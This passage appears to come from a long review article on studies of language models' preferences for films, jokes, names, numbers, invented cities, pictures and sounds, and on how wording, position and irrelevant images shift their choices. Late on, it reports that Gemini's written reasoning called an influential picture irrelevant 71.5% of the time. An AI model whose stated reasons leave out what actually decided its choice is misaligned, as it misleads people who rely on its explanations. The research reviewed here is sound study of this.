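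A single ranking still fails to predict many of a model's choices. When Jee and Shaw fitted the formula to four-fifths of a model's choices, it correctly predicted 69 to 83% of the rest.

Other models have been much less consistent about jokes. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, which of two jokes was funnier. They used every pair from a set of 50 jokes, with four wordings and both orders. They compared the choices with a null model that has a single ranking and the same amount of random noise on every item. The choices broke strong stochastic transitivity more often than this null model allows, even with the wording and order fixed. For five of the seven models, a mixture of several rankings described the choices better than one ranking.

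Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model contains many perspectives, each with its own consistent ordering. However, they found similar inconsistency when they asked which of two American cities had the larger population. It took the equivalent of almost five rankings to describe the answers about cities from one small model, OLMo 3 7B. Since that question has a correct answer, a model whose answers don't fit one ranking may just have patchy knowledge. The results for films probably also differ because Jee and Shaw deliberately chose three very different groups of films, which makes many triads easy to order. Several of their models are also more capable than the ones that compared jokes.

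### Acclaim against popularity

Every model chose acclaimed-only films over commercial-only films more often than not.

| Model | Acclaimed-only beats commercial-only | Acclaimed hit beats commercial-only | Acclaimed hit beats acclaimed-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8% | 90.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 70.3% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 91.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% | 79.9% | 50.6% |
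| Mistral Large 3 | 84.1% | 89.0% | 41.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 77.1% | 89.7% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 79.7% | 85.2% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 66.3% | 76.6% | 46.3% |

The typical commercial-only film has about 12 times as many IMDb votes as the typical acclaimed-only film, yet it usually loses. This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation for the preferences, that models favour whatever their training data mentions most.

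Jee and Shaw expected acclaimed hits, which have both critical acclaim and commercial success, to beat acclaimed-only films. Only GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano and Mistral Small 3.2 clearly chose that way. Mistral Large 3 and Qwen2.5-Plus picked the acclaimed hit in only 41 to 42% of pairings. Jee and Shaw mark those two results as not statistically significant, even though they mark GPT-5.4's 52.7%, which is much closer to an even split, as highly significant. They presumably tested only for wins by the acclaimed hits. A test in both directions would almost certainly show that Mistral Large 3 and Qwen2.5-Plus favoured the acclaimed-only films.

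For all four companies, the larger model favoured acclaimed-only over commercial-only films more strongly than the smaller one did. The difference ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Mistral to 17.5 for OpenAI. This may simply be because larger models have learned more about obscure films. If so, their preference for *Yojimbo* over *Cars 2* should grow with size, while their preference for *The Godfather* over *Cars 2* should stay about the same, because even a small model has learned a lot about *The Godfather*. OpenAI's and Mistral's models fit this pattern. In Anthropic's and Alibaba's models, both preferences grew, so Jee and Shaw infer that something besides knowledge of obscure films changes with size in those families.

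The difference between companies may simply be due to how much room their small models had to improve. OpenAI's and Mistral's small models already chose acclaimed hits over commercial-only films about 90% of the time, and none of the eight models went much higher. Anthropic's and Alibaba's small models did so 80% and 77% of the time. The larger and smaller models can also differ in their post-training and release date, so four pairs are too few to show that size itself is responsible.

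### How much people discuss a film, and how well they rate it

Acclaimed films differ from commercial ones in ways other than acclaim. To separate some of these differences, Jee and Shaw used regression, which estimates how each property relates to a film's strength in each model's ranking while holding the others fixed. In the table, 0 is the average strength of acclaimed hits, and the other figures are distances from it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the strengths vary.

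| Held constant | Acclaimed-only films | Commercial-only films | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.22 | −1.19 | 27.0% |
| Era | −0.14 | −1.14 | 30.0% |
| Era and number of IMDb votes | +0.64 | −0.80 | 40.5% |
| Era, votes and IMDb user rating | +0.55 | −0.15 | 54.0% |

Commercial-only films rank more than a standard deviation below acclaimed hits, but most of that gap disappears when the regression controls for IMDb ratings (last row). The models therefore show little bias against commercial films as such. They rank *Cars 2* low largely because of its low IMDb rating, whatever its box office.

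User rating was also the strongest predictor of a film's position. This makes Jee and Shaw's name for the pattern, "critical acclaim orientation", slightly misleading, since most people who rate films on IMDb are not critics. But critics and the public may disagree less than box-office figures suggest. Live Science's *Study: Ordinary People Have Good Taste, Too* describes an analysis of ordinary web users' reviews, some of them from IMDb, by Morris Holbrook of Columbia University and Michela Addis of Bocconi University. After controlling for marketing, they found that ordinary viewers and experts tended to agree on which films were good. IMDb raters also choose what to watch. Someone who seeks out *Pather Panchali*, a Bengali film from 1955, is more likely to admire it than a random member of the public. A high user rating can therefore reflect an enthusiastic minority whose taste is close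 to that of critics.

Acclaimed-only films start slightly behind acclaimed hits but move well ahead once the regression holds the number of votes constant. Jee and Shaw got a similar result when they added the number of times people had edited each film's Wikipedia page, another measure of how much people write about the film.

This reversal depends heavily on the regression's assumption that each doubling of votes raises a film's strength by the same amount. The typical acclaimed hit has 47 times as many votes as the typical acclaimed-only film, so there are probably few films with similar vote counts to compare directly across the two groups. But extra votes may stop mattering once a model knows a film well. In that case, the correction penalises *The Godfather* for fame that gave it no advantage, and part of the reversal is an artefact of the assumption.

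The regression also treats its 1,600 data points as independent, though they come from eight fairly similar models ranking the same 200 films. If the models agreed completely, the margins of uncertainty would need to be about 2.8 times wider (the square root of 8). The small remaining penalty for commercial-only films would then be indistinguishable from zero, but the advantage of acclaimed-only films would still be statistically significant.

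### Prestige, coverage and the refusal of other tastes

Jee and Shaw offer three interpretations of the reversal. Commercial success may add nothing once critics admire a film. The models may have read too little about acclaimed-only films for the raw scores to show how strongly the models favour those films. The third and most speculative interpretation is that commercial success counts slightly against an acclaimed film.

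If commercial success had no effect on the models' preferences, acclaimed-only films and acclaimed hits should be about level at equal visibility, but the acclaimed-only films lead. Thin coverage would explain why correcting for votes raises those films, but not why the models favour them in the first place. A penalty for commercial success would explain the lead. Two large models chose acclaimed-only films over acclaimed hits even without the correction, which is some direct evidence for a penalty. GPT-5.4 leaned slightly the other way, however, so any such penalty isn't common to all large models.

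Jee and Shaw draw on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu for the idea of a penalty. In *Distinction*, a study of taste in 1960s France, Bourdieu argued that people with a good education and a cultivated manner have a large say in what counts as good taste. He also argued that taste sets people apart from those with lower status, partly through rejection. Jee and Shaw quote his remark that tastes are "asserted purely negatively, by the refusal of other tastes". They also cite Bethany Bryson's 1996 analysis of musical dislikes, which found that people reject low-status genres to set themselves apart.

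Surveys that Jee and Shaw cite show that art-house cinema appeals mostly to professionals and people with university degrees. Much of the writing about films like *Yojimbo*, from reviews to course reading lists, is probably by and for the same people. A model that learned from this writing could reproduce the writers' ranking of films, and perhaps their disdain for blockbusters, even though it has no social position to defend. Jee and Shaw suggest that the models favor one part of the dominant culture over another. The over-representation of wealthy Western countries in training data, a common complaint, doesn't explain the pattern well, because Hollywood blockbusters come from those countries too.

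The experiment can't show whether the models disdain the films they rank low. Bradley–Terry strengths are only relative, so a model that is drawn to *Yojimbo* and indifferent to *Cars 2* could make the same choices as one that is indifferent to *Yojimbo* and averse to *Cars 2*. A researcher could try to separate attraction from aversion by having models rate films one at a time, or by allowing them to answer "neither".

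### Recommending films to other people

When the four larger models ranked films to recommend to a general audience, their rankings correlated only weakly (0.26 to 0.31) with their preference rankings. At a correlation of 0.3, two films picked at random would be in the same order in both rankings about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Between rankings produced by the three wordings of the preference question, the figure is about 83%.

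A model that favours *Yojimbo* when asked for its preference may therefore still suggest *Cars 2* to a family choosing a film. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) similarly reports that language models working as recommenders are biased towards popular items. Jee and Shaw are still concerned about requests whose purpose is unclear. Someone who asks what is worth seeing might want a film they would enjoy or one that critics consider important, and the model has to guess which.

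The low correlation doesn't show that the models can accurately predict what the public wants. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models' predictions of musical taste against a 2012 American arts survey. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the age, sex, income and other details of 9,249 respondents, then had the models say, answering as each respondent, whether they liked to listen to each of 17 genres.

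Real respondents liked 24% of the genres on average, while their simulated counterparts liked 40 to 46%. In GPT-4.1's simulation, about 82% of people enjoyed folk music, compared with 19% of real respondents. The simulated answers also failed to reproduce which tastes go together. In the survey, people who liked blues often liked classic rock as well, but that link was almost absent in the simulations. Across all pairs of genres, the simulated links were almost unrelated to the real ones.

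Ma and colleagues found that the exaggeration was greatest for genres that rarely reach the charts. If models make the same mistake about films, they overestimate how much the general audience likes obscure ones. Their own preferences would then differ from public taste even more than a correlation of 0.3 indicates. But a music genre is much broader than a single film, and the three models are older than most of those that ranked the films, so the mistake may not apply to films.

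A model's favourite album can depend on who is asking. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) repeatedly asked a model to name the single best album. It named Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82 to 90% of runs, depending on the temperature, and the Beatles' *Abbey Road* in the rest. When the prompt described the user as American, *Abbey Road* became the most common answer at two of the three temperatures. It also became the most common answer when the user's stated age rose from 60 to 70.

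The form of the question also mattered. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino let the model list several albums, the Beatles' *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* appeared most often, and *The Dark Side of the Moon* generally came third or fourth. The model seems to draw on a small set of famous albums and choose among them depending on the question. All three albums are acclaimed and enormously popular, so we can't tell from these answers whether the model named them because of their acclaim or their popularity.

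### Titles and reputations

Jee and Shaw gave the models only each film's title and year, so the models may have been repeating the films' reputations. A stable memory of reviewers' opinions would produce equally steady rankings.

The low rank of *Twenty Years Later*, a Brazilian documentary from 1984, supports this reading. It belongs to the acclaimed-only group, but all eight models ranked it low, and its neighbours near the bottom of the combined ranking, such as *The Angry Birds Movie* and *Cars 2*, are commercial-only films. The documentary's English title is an ordinary phrase that the models may not connect with its reputation. Its Portuguese title, *Cabra Marcado para Morrer*, is much more distinctive. Jee and Shaw used the titles common in English-language criticism and didn't test whether original titles would change the rankings. If the film ranked much higher under its Portuguese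 title, that would suggest that, at least in this case, the models had been ranking by how well they recognised a title.

Low recognition could also explain why two of the other films rank low. *The Fantastic Four: First Steps* came out in 2025 and the Chinese racing comedy *Pegasus 2* in 2024, so the training data for some of the models may have included little about them. The regression controls for era only in broad bands, and the latest band covers everything since 2000.

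Reputation is also closer to aesthetic judgement than to preference. All three preference wordings are about which film the model likes, and none is about which film is better. If a model's ranking for "better" matched its ranking for "prefer" as closely as the rankings from the three preference wordings match one another, that would suggest the model draws on the same critical opinion to answer both questions. A clear difference would be more interesting, because it would show that the model's preferences differ from its own judgements of quality.

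Jee and Shaw leave open whether the models' preference for acclaimed films comes from film criticism in the main training or from the people who rated the models' answers during post-training. Comparing a model before and after post-training would help, because a preference it already had could not have come from those raters.

Jee and Shaw also propose giving the models plot summaries instead of titles and years. If *Yojimbo* still beat *Cars 2*, the choice would depend on something in the story, though not on how either film looks or sounds. But a model can easily recognise a famous plot, so a researcher would have to change the summary of *The Godfather* enough to disguise the film without losing what makes the story good.

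## Names, numbers and invented cities, and how wording changes the choice

The film rankings may be steady only because people have written so much about which films are good. People have written much less about whether 742 is better than 318, or Laura better than Kevin. Blumer and colleagues at Google and Cornell University had models choose between such items, and varied the question far more than Jee and Shaw did.

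They used 200 whole numbers below 1,000, the 100 most common female and 100 most common male names in the 2020 US census, and 199 fictional city names written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They arranged each set in a random ring and paired every item with its two neighbours, which gave about 200 pairs per set. They had a model paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" to get 50 versions. Every pair appeared in both orders with every version, so each model made about 200 × 2 × 50 = 20,000 choices per set.

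### Larger numbers and fashionable names

Blumer and colleagues tested 29 features that might sway a choice. For each feature, they took the pairs in which one item had more of it and counted how often that item won. A win rate of 0.5 means the feature made no difference.

| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
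| Prime number | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Name starts with a vowel | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Name more common among babies born in 2020 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Name more common among babies born in 1960 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Name has more soft "bouba" letters | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Name appears first in the question | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

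To judge whether a win rate differs meaningfully from 0.5, Blumer and colleagues compared the models with simulated choosers that followed a random ranking. With 200 pairs, such a chooser's win rate on a feature unrelated to its ranking usually falls between about 0.42 and 0.58. The range is wider for vowels and primes, roughly 0.37 to 0.63, because fewer than a third of the pairs differ on them. The preferences for larger numbers and fashionable names are well outside these ranges. The preference for primes is clear in three of the models. The preference for soft letters is only just outside the range at best, and one of the three random rankings that Blumer and colleagues print favoured the softer name 58% of the time.

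The features also overlap. Olivia starts with a vowel, contains a rare letter and was extremely popular for girls born in 2020, so a model that picks Olivia could be responding to any of the three. Blumer and colleagues used regression to separate the features, then checked the results on new pairs that differed in one feature and were otherwise matched as closely as possible. The regression predicted the choices on these pairs well, with correlations of 0.88 for names and 0.94 for numbers.

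Matching the pairs changed the result for multiples of ten. In the original pairs, most of the models chose them less than half the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini chose them only 37% of the time. In the matched pairs, being a multiple of ten raised a number's win rate by 31 to 35% over an even split. The models may like round numbers but have usually passed them over in the original pairs, probably because they also tended to favour primes and larger digit sums. A multiple of ten can't be prime, and its last digit adds nothing to its digit sum.

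The preference for larger numbers is probably not aesthetic. The model isn't told what the numbers measure, so it could easily treat "prefer" as it would for money or test scores, where more is better. Preferences between names are more plausibly aesthetic. When Blumer and colleagues had a second model read the reasoning behind choices between names, the second model often listed the names' sound, their cultural associations and how modern they seemed.

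### Bouba and kiki

The paper's title, *Bouba Beats Kiki*, refers to an effect psychologists have studied since the 1920s. People tend to match soft-sounding invented words, such as "bouba" or "maluma", with rounded shapes, and hard-sounding ones, such as "kiki" or "takete", with spiky shapes.

*The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems* describes an online experiment with speakers of 25 languages, which span nine language families and ten writing systems. The effect was no stronger in scripts that write "bouba" with rounder letters, so people are probably responding to the sounds rather than the letter shapes. *Resolving the bouba-kiki effect enigma* reports that consonants matter more than vowels, and traces the effect to physical properties of round and spiky objects. The effect doesn't require language. Loconsole and Regolin (2026), in *Matching sounds to shapes*,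 tested domestic chicks one and three days after hatching, and the chicks chose the spiky shape when they heard "kiki" and the round one when they heard "bouba".

The human bouba-kiki effect is about which words people match to which shapes, not which ones they like. A person who matches "bouba" to a round shape may still prefer spiky shapes, or the name Kiki. The effect therefore doesn't predict that a model will pick the name with the larger share of soft letters, which is what Blumer and colleagues tested. Models may not even share the human effect. *A Heart Means Recursion* (Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which vision-language models did not reliably match the words to the shapes.

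### Fifty ways to ask

Blumer and colleagues compared the 50 wordings on 21 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's preferences, and in all 21 the win rates varied between wordings by more than chance would produce. The variation was greatest for numbers. The effect of wording differed between models, and for Gemini 3 Flash an overall test found no clear effect on choices between names or between numbers. Across all models and sets, wording accounted for 1% to 20% of the variation in choices.

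Some of these shifts are easy to understand. When asked which name "you would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly gave the one that comes first in the alphabet. That is a reasonable reading of the question, so the 50 versions did not all mean the same thing. Other versions were about which option has "greater intrinsic value" or is "more fitting", and answers to those are closer to judgements than preferences.

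Other shifts have no obvious cause. For example, the plain paraphrase "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" was also an outlier. Wordings that gave an instruction seemed to push Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the option it saw first. Wordings about feeling or appeal produced weaker leanings towards alphabetical order and first position than wordings about deciding or judging, which is a small reason to ask about taste in terms of feeling or appeal.

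Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first name 82% of the time, by far the strongest position bias in the experiment. Every pair appeared in both orders, so this bias didn't favour any particular name, but it pulled every feature's win rate towards 0.5. Haiku must have chosen by position at least 64% of the time, because 0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82. It could then have chosen by the names at most 36% of the time, so no feature's win rate could exceed 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68.

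Haiku's win rate for names popular in 2020 was 0.65, close to that ceiling. When it did not simply take the first name, it must have chosen the more fashionable one over 90% of the time, even though its taste for fashionable names looks weaker overall than the other models'. Position bias also varied with the type of item. Haiku chose the first option in 63% of questions about numbers and 51% of those about cities, while GPT-5 Mini chose the first city only 39% of the time. A single measurement of a model's position bias therefore can't be used to correct its results for every type of item.

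### Counting the choices that contradict a ranking

A ring of 200 pairs is enough to estimate win rates but not to rank 200 names, because each name is compared with only two others. To measure consistency, Blumer and colleagues went back to an older dataset in which a model had compared every possible pair in both orders. The names in that dataset came from a language model, not the census.

Their measure is the minimum feedback arc set, the smallest group of choices that must be removed to leave a perfect ranking. An arc is a choice drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. The earlier example of five pictures had ten choices, three of which formed a circle. Removing any one of those three breaks the circle, so only one of the ten choices has to go and the score is 10%. The exact minimum is hard to find for 200 items, so Blumer and colleagues used a fast approximation, which can overstate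 the inconsistency but never understate it.

The first analysis used the majority answer to each question across the 50 wordings. These answers contradicted the best ranking in 7% of choices between names, 9% between cities and 17% between numbers. Single wordings were less consistent, with contradiction rates of 10 to 28% for names, excluding one wording that made the model sort alphabetically.

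Position bias probably explains much of the difference. If each pair is shown in both orders, a model that always takes the first option picks each item once, so half of its choices contradict any ranking. A score of 28% could therefore come from a model that follows position in 56% of pairs and a perfect ranking in the rest. Voting across wordings can cancel some of this bias, because different wordings favour different positions. But as Wasson and colleagues found with moral choices, a consistent average may not match any ranking the model actually follows.

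The scores for numbers ranged from 0.2% to about a third. The model answered most consistently when asked which number it would put first. It followed a simple rule, sorting the numbers by size, much like the earlier program that sorts films by title. The wording that came closest to asking about taste, "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?", produced some of the least consistent answers.

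### Where the options come from

People often ask a model to suggest names and then pick the best one. Blumer and colleagues found that the suggestions affect which one it picks in a way that is easy to miss.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its city names in themed runs, such as Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell, and ended with 18 places from the computer game *The Sims 4*. Blumer and colleagues had another model sort the list into 19 themes, then calculated how often Gemini chose a city from each theme over cities from the others. Under nearly all 50 wordings, Gemini favoured mythical places such as Avalon, ancient cities such as Troy, and the places from *The Sims 4*. It tended to reject names based on medieval trades, such as Wainwright's Wheel, and on chess, such as Pawn's Opening.

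The chooser saw only two names at a time, so the order of the list could not have directly affected its choices. The list matters because it determines which themes are available. If the first step produces mostly trades and chess, the model will pick a "favourite" from themes it usually rejects. This effect may be stronger in newer models, since some divide a list into themed groups without being asked.

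The apparent preferences for themes may also reflect simpler properties of the names. Several of the favoured "fictional" cities are real and famous, including Rome and Athens, so Gemini may be choosing names it has often read. The models also tended to prefer shorter city names, choosing the longer one only 39 to 43% of the time, and the names based on trades are mostly long. Pairing famous and obscure names of the same length could separate these explanations.

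### Several rankings in one model

Some inconsistency remains even when wording and position stay fixed, as the earlier comparison of jokes showed. Chawla and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model contains several rankings, and they express the idea as a formula.

It extends Bradley–Terry by having the model draw one ranking for each answer. The chance that the model picks joke i over joke j is:

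P(i over j) = Σ π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × p(i,k) / (p(i,k) + p(j,k)) ]

The sum is over the rankings k. The model uses ranking k with probability π(k). Then, with probability α(k), it picks either option with equal chance, and otherwise it chooses according to the strengths p, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose a model has two rankings, one that favours puns and one that favours absurd jokes. With either ranking, it chooses by coin flip a fifth of the time. The first ranking makes a certain pun nine times as strong as a certain absurd joke, so the pun wins 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. The second ranking reverses the strengths, so the pun wins 18% of the time. If the model uses the first ranking for 60% of its answers and the second for the rest, the pun wins about 56% overall. An experimenter who saw only that figure would think the model had almost no preference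 between the two jokes, even though each ranking strongly favours one of them.

A formula with more rankings has more adjustable numbers, so it will nearly always fit the data it was built on. Chawla and colleagues therefore tested the mixture on pairs left out of the fitting, holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time. It usually predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit and for comparisons of the half-lives of radioactive isotopes. The gain was small or absent for jokes, the only aesthetic task.

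That weakens the case for several tastes in humour. The fitted number of rankings for jokes ranged from 1 to about 3.5, but the highest figure, for OLMo 3 7B, came from a calculation that had not converged properly. The figure for Gemma 4 31B, 3.1, was more reliable. That model needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas about who should die, so a model can have a single set of preferences on one subject and several on another.

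The earlier results on city populations suggest that patchy knowledge can also add rankings. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's fitted rankings put Denver third among 50 cities, while the most heavily used one put it 41st. A model could likewise have learned conflicting things about a joke.

The mixture suggests that a new wording may change how often the model uses each ranking it already has, rather than create a preference. If so, "Which would you put first?" would make the model rank by size or alphabet more often, and "which do you fancy?" would spread its answers over several rankings. Chawla and colleagues used only four wordings, too few to test this well. With 50, a researcher could check whether the rankings stay the same across wordings while their weights change.

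### Adding an irrelevant picture

Tartaglini and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Stanford University, tested whether adding a picture of a simple coloured shape to a prompt would change the answers of three vision-language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Most of their experiments were about programming. For one problem, Claude and GPT-5.4 never chose recursion, in which a function calls itself, when there was no picture, but always chose it when shown a picture of a red heart.

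The three models also answered short preference questions, such as "blue or red?" and "summer or winter?", with five pictures: a red circle, a red square, a pink heart, a green triangle and a blue triangle. All three changed some of their answers. Red and pink shapes moved answers from blue to red, and triangles moved them from four to three. Blue triangles moved Gemini and GPT-5.4 from summer to winter. The pink heart made Claude choose a whale over an octopus, which is harder to explain.

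The prompt's wording weakens this evidence against stable preferences. It began "Looking at the provided image, which do you prefer", which implied that the picture was relevant to the question when it wasn't. A person told to look at a red circle before choosing between blue and red might reasonably answer "red" too. In the programming task, the shapes changed the choice even when the prompt did not mention them, though different shapes then had the strongest effects. The preference questions should also be tested with a prompt that doesn't mention the image.

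In one of two controls, Tartaglini and colleagues had the models choose between meaningless six-character strings. The pictures of shapes had no effect on Claude's and Gemini's choices, and changed GPT-5.4's choices in only three of nine pairs. This suggests that the pictures affect choices through their meaning, since a red circle is related to "red" but not to "5lxo6q". But a model might have chosen between the strings purely by position, in which case it had no preference for a picture to change.

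The other control replaced the shapes with random visual noise, and several of the ordinary preferences still shifted strongly. This is stronger evidence against firm preferences than the result with shapes, because a pink heart could at least suggest something about whales. Noise means nothing, so a preference that changes because of it can't have been very firm.

The models' explanations did little to reveal the influence. When a shape had changed Gemini's behaviour in the programming task, its written reasoning still described the shape as irrelevant 71.5% of the time. Likewise, a model that says it chose a name for its pleasant sound may be leaving out what decided the choice.

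### Why the film rankings look steadier

Jee and Shaw found that three wordings produced nearly the same ranking of films, while Blumer and colleagues found that wording changed every preference they examined in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Films | Names, numbers and cities |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 films from three very different groups | About 200 items per set, mostly without reputations |
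| Wordings | Three for preference, one for recommendation | 50 |
| Temperature | 0 | 1 |
| Comparison between wordings | Correlation between whole rankings | Win rate of one feature at a time |

Differences in temperature don't explain why a change of wording shifts a win rate. Blumer and colleagues repeated the experiment with three models at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.7. Most win rates moved by 0.01 or less, and the largest change was 0.05. Haiku picked the first name 82% of the time at all three settings. Temperature could still affect a count of circles, because individual answers can flip more often while the average stays the same.

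The studies' different statistics explain more of the gap between their results. At a correlation of 0.85, about one pair of films in six still changes order between wordings, so the film rankings also changed considerably. Blumer and colleagues tested whether the win rates varied at all beyond chance. With 50 wordings, that test can detect swings of a few percentage points, which would hardly change a ranking of 200 items. Wording can therefore affect a model's choices while leaving its ranking mostly the same.

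Models' choices between films don't seem to fit a single ranking better than their choices between names, though the measures are only roughly comparable. Jee and Shaw's film rankings failed to predict 17 to 31% of held-out choices, while 10 to 28% of choices between names contradicted the best ranking under a single wording. The film test was harder because it used choices that had played no part in building the rankings, and because after an initial round Jee and Shaw deliberately concentrated on films of similar strength, which are the hardest to order. They estimate that their rankings reached 82 to 90% of the highest accuracy possible given how consistent the models' choices were.

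The choice of wordings also matters. "Prefer", "like more" and "closer to your taste" mean nearly the same thing. The film rankings did change when the question was about recommending a film, and some of the 50 questions about names change the purpose in a similar way. But a change of purpose can't fully explain the results, since the request to "identify your preferred option" keeps the purpose and still produced unusual answers.

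The items probably account for much of the remaining difference. A model's training data contains thousands of opinions about *The Godfather*, which the model can draw on however the experimenter phrases the question. The data contains very little about whether 742 is a nicer number than 318, so small features of the prompt have more influence on that choice. This fits the results, in which wording changed choices between numbers more than choices between names.

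Claude Haiku 4.5 took part in both experiments, which allows a rough comparison of how much position affected its choices. It chose acclaimed hits over films that were only commercially successful 79.9% of the time. By the same arithmetic as for names, it picked the first film in at most about 70% of those comparisons, compared with 82% for names. Position therefore had less influence where the films differed clearly in reputation. It may still have mattered for films closer in reputation, which would help explain why Haiku's film rankings varied more between runs than any other model's.

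A direct test would be to ask the same models all 50 questions about the same 200 films. If reputation keeps the rankings steady, the rank of *The Godfather* should hardly change with the wording, while the ranks of little-known films should change much more.

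## Pictures and sounds that models say they like

Experimenters can show vision-language models actual pictures, not just words such as film titles and names. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) had models compare pictures with other pictures and sounds with other sounds. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the paper, which shares several authors with *Utility Engineering*.

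The researchers were measuring what they call functional wellbeing, rather than taste. This is the degree to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything. Most of the experiences were conversations, such as a user thanking the model or trying to trick it into breaking its rules. The pictures and sounds are a smaller part of the work, but they bear most directly on aesthetic preference.

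### The question and the scale

Ren and colleagues asked 56 models to compare pairs of experiences, which included conversations, pictures and sounds. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical critique of this and similar experiments, quotes the prompt. The prompt gives the model two experiences, A and B, and asks, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" The model has to answer with one letter.

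Asking what made a model happy is different from asking what it prefers. Picasso painted *Guernica*, with its screaming faces and dying horse, in response to the bombing of a Basque town. Many people would rather look at it than at a snapshot of a kitten, but few would say it made them happier. A model with the same taste would have to choose the kitten to answer truthfully when asked which picture made it happier.

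Ren and colleagues turned the choices into scores with Thurstone's formula. The formula depends only on the differences between the items' average values, so adding 10 to every picture's average would not change the predicted choices. A lower score for *Guernica* than for the kitten therefore doesn't show whether the model dislikes *Guernica* or just likes it less than the kitten.

To tell these apart, the scale needs a zero point, where an experience is neither good nor bad. Williams reports that Ren and colleagues located one, and that they also had models compare bundles of several options. Bundles can fix a zero if the values of their parts add up. Suppose the kitten is worth 2 and *Guernica* is worth −1, so the pair is worth 1. The model should then choose the kitten alone over the pair. If both values were 10 higher, the kitten would be worth 12 and the pair 21, so the model should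 choose the pair. Choices between single pictures would be the same in both cases. But values may not simply add up, since a second picture of a kitten may add much less than the first.

The zero point for conversations is plausible. The Center for AI Safety's web summary, also titled *AI Wellbeing*, lists two kinds of conversation close to zero: legal work at +0.13 and handling nonsensical input at −0.04. A user sharing good personal news scores +2.30, and an attempt to trick the model into breaking its rules scores −1.63.

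### Kittens above skulls

The highest-ranked pictures showed mountain lakes and rainforests, happy faces (especially children and families), cute animals such as sleeping cats, and illustrated countryside in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The lowest-ranked pictures showed violence, armed militants, arachnids, explosive devices, screaming faces, skulls, notorious criminals such as Jeffrey Epstein, and some political scenes. These lists come from *Be Nice to Your AIs, Study Might Suggest* (2026), a blog post that quotes the paper.

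Most people would probably rank these pictures similarly. People agree more about faces and landscapes than about art, so it is hard to tell from these pictures whether a model is expressing its own preference or predicting human taste.

The ranking also seems to depend more on what the pictures show than on how they look. A photograph of Jeffrey Epstein can be well lit and well composed, so a model would rank it low only because it recognises him. *Guernica* would presumably rank low too, since it shows violence and screaming faces. The Ghibli-style scenes are the only entry on either list defined partly by drawing style, and they also show pleasant countryside.

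An experimenter could separate subject from appearance by varying them independently, for example by having the model compare a blurred, badly framed photograph of a kitten with a fine still life of a skull. Another test would replace the pictures with short captions, such as "a sleeping cat" and "a skull". If the model ranked the captions in the same order as the pictures, it could have produced its ranking without seeing anything. Appearance matters a lot to people when the subjects are similar. In Pugach and colleagues' experiment, people ranked the same sitters in paintings and in photographs, and the two rankings were almost unrelated.

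Music scored far higher than any other category of sound. Its median score was about +0.8, while every other category, including speech and animal noises, scored mostly below zero. These negative scores mean that models dislike those sounds only if zero means indifference. If zero is instead the average score, music's large lead would by itself push the other categories below zero.

The gap in scores between music and everything else is also weak evidence of musical taste. People make music mainly for others to enjoy, but make most recordings of speech for other reasons, so a model could give a clip a high score just by recognising it as music. A test of taste would have to compare pieces of music with one another.

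### One model and 64 landscapes

A much smaller project avoids some of these problems. *Molmo's Favourite Image* describes how a doctoral student spent a Sunday finding out which of 64 pictures a small open-weight vision-language model, Molmo 7B-D, liked best. The student considered famous paintings, but realised that the model might judge them by commentary in its training data, so used recent AI-generated pictures instead. The student searched mainly for watercolour landscapes and excluded any with people in them. Because the subjects were so similar, the model's choice was more likely to depend on appearance.

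The student placed two pictures side by side in one image and asked Molmo whether it preferred the left or the right one. The student read the model's internal scores for "L" and "R", which determine how probable each answer is, instead of collecting answers. Molmo favoured whichever picture was on the left, so the student showed every pair in both orders.

The correction for position is simple if the bias is constant. Suppose the score for a picture is its appeal, w, plus a fixed bonus for its position, b(L) or b(R). With picture A on the left, the left score exceeds the right by:

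w(A) − w(B) + b(L) − b(R)

With B on the left, the difference is:

w(B) − w(A) + b(L) − b(R)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bonuses and leaves 2(w(A) − w(B)). The correction would fail if the bonus depended on the pictures. Blumer and colleagues found that position bias varies between names, numbers and cities, but it may well vary less among 64 similar landscapes.

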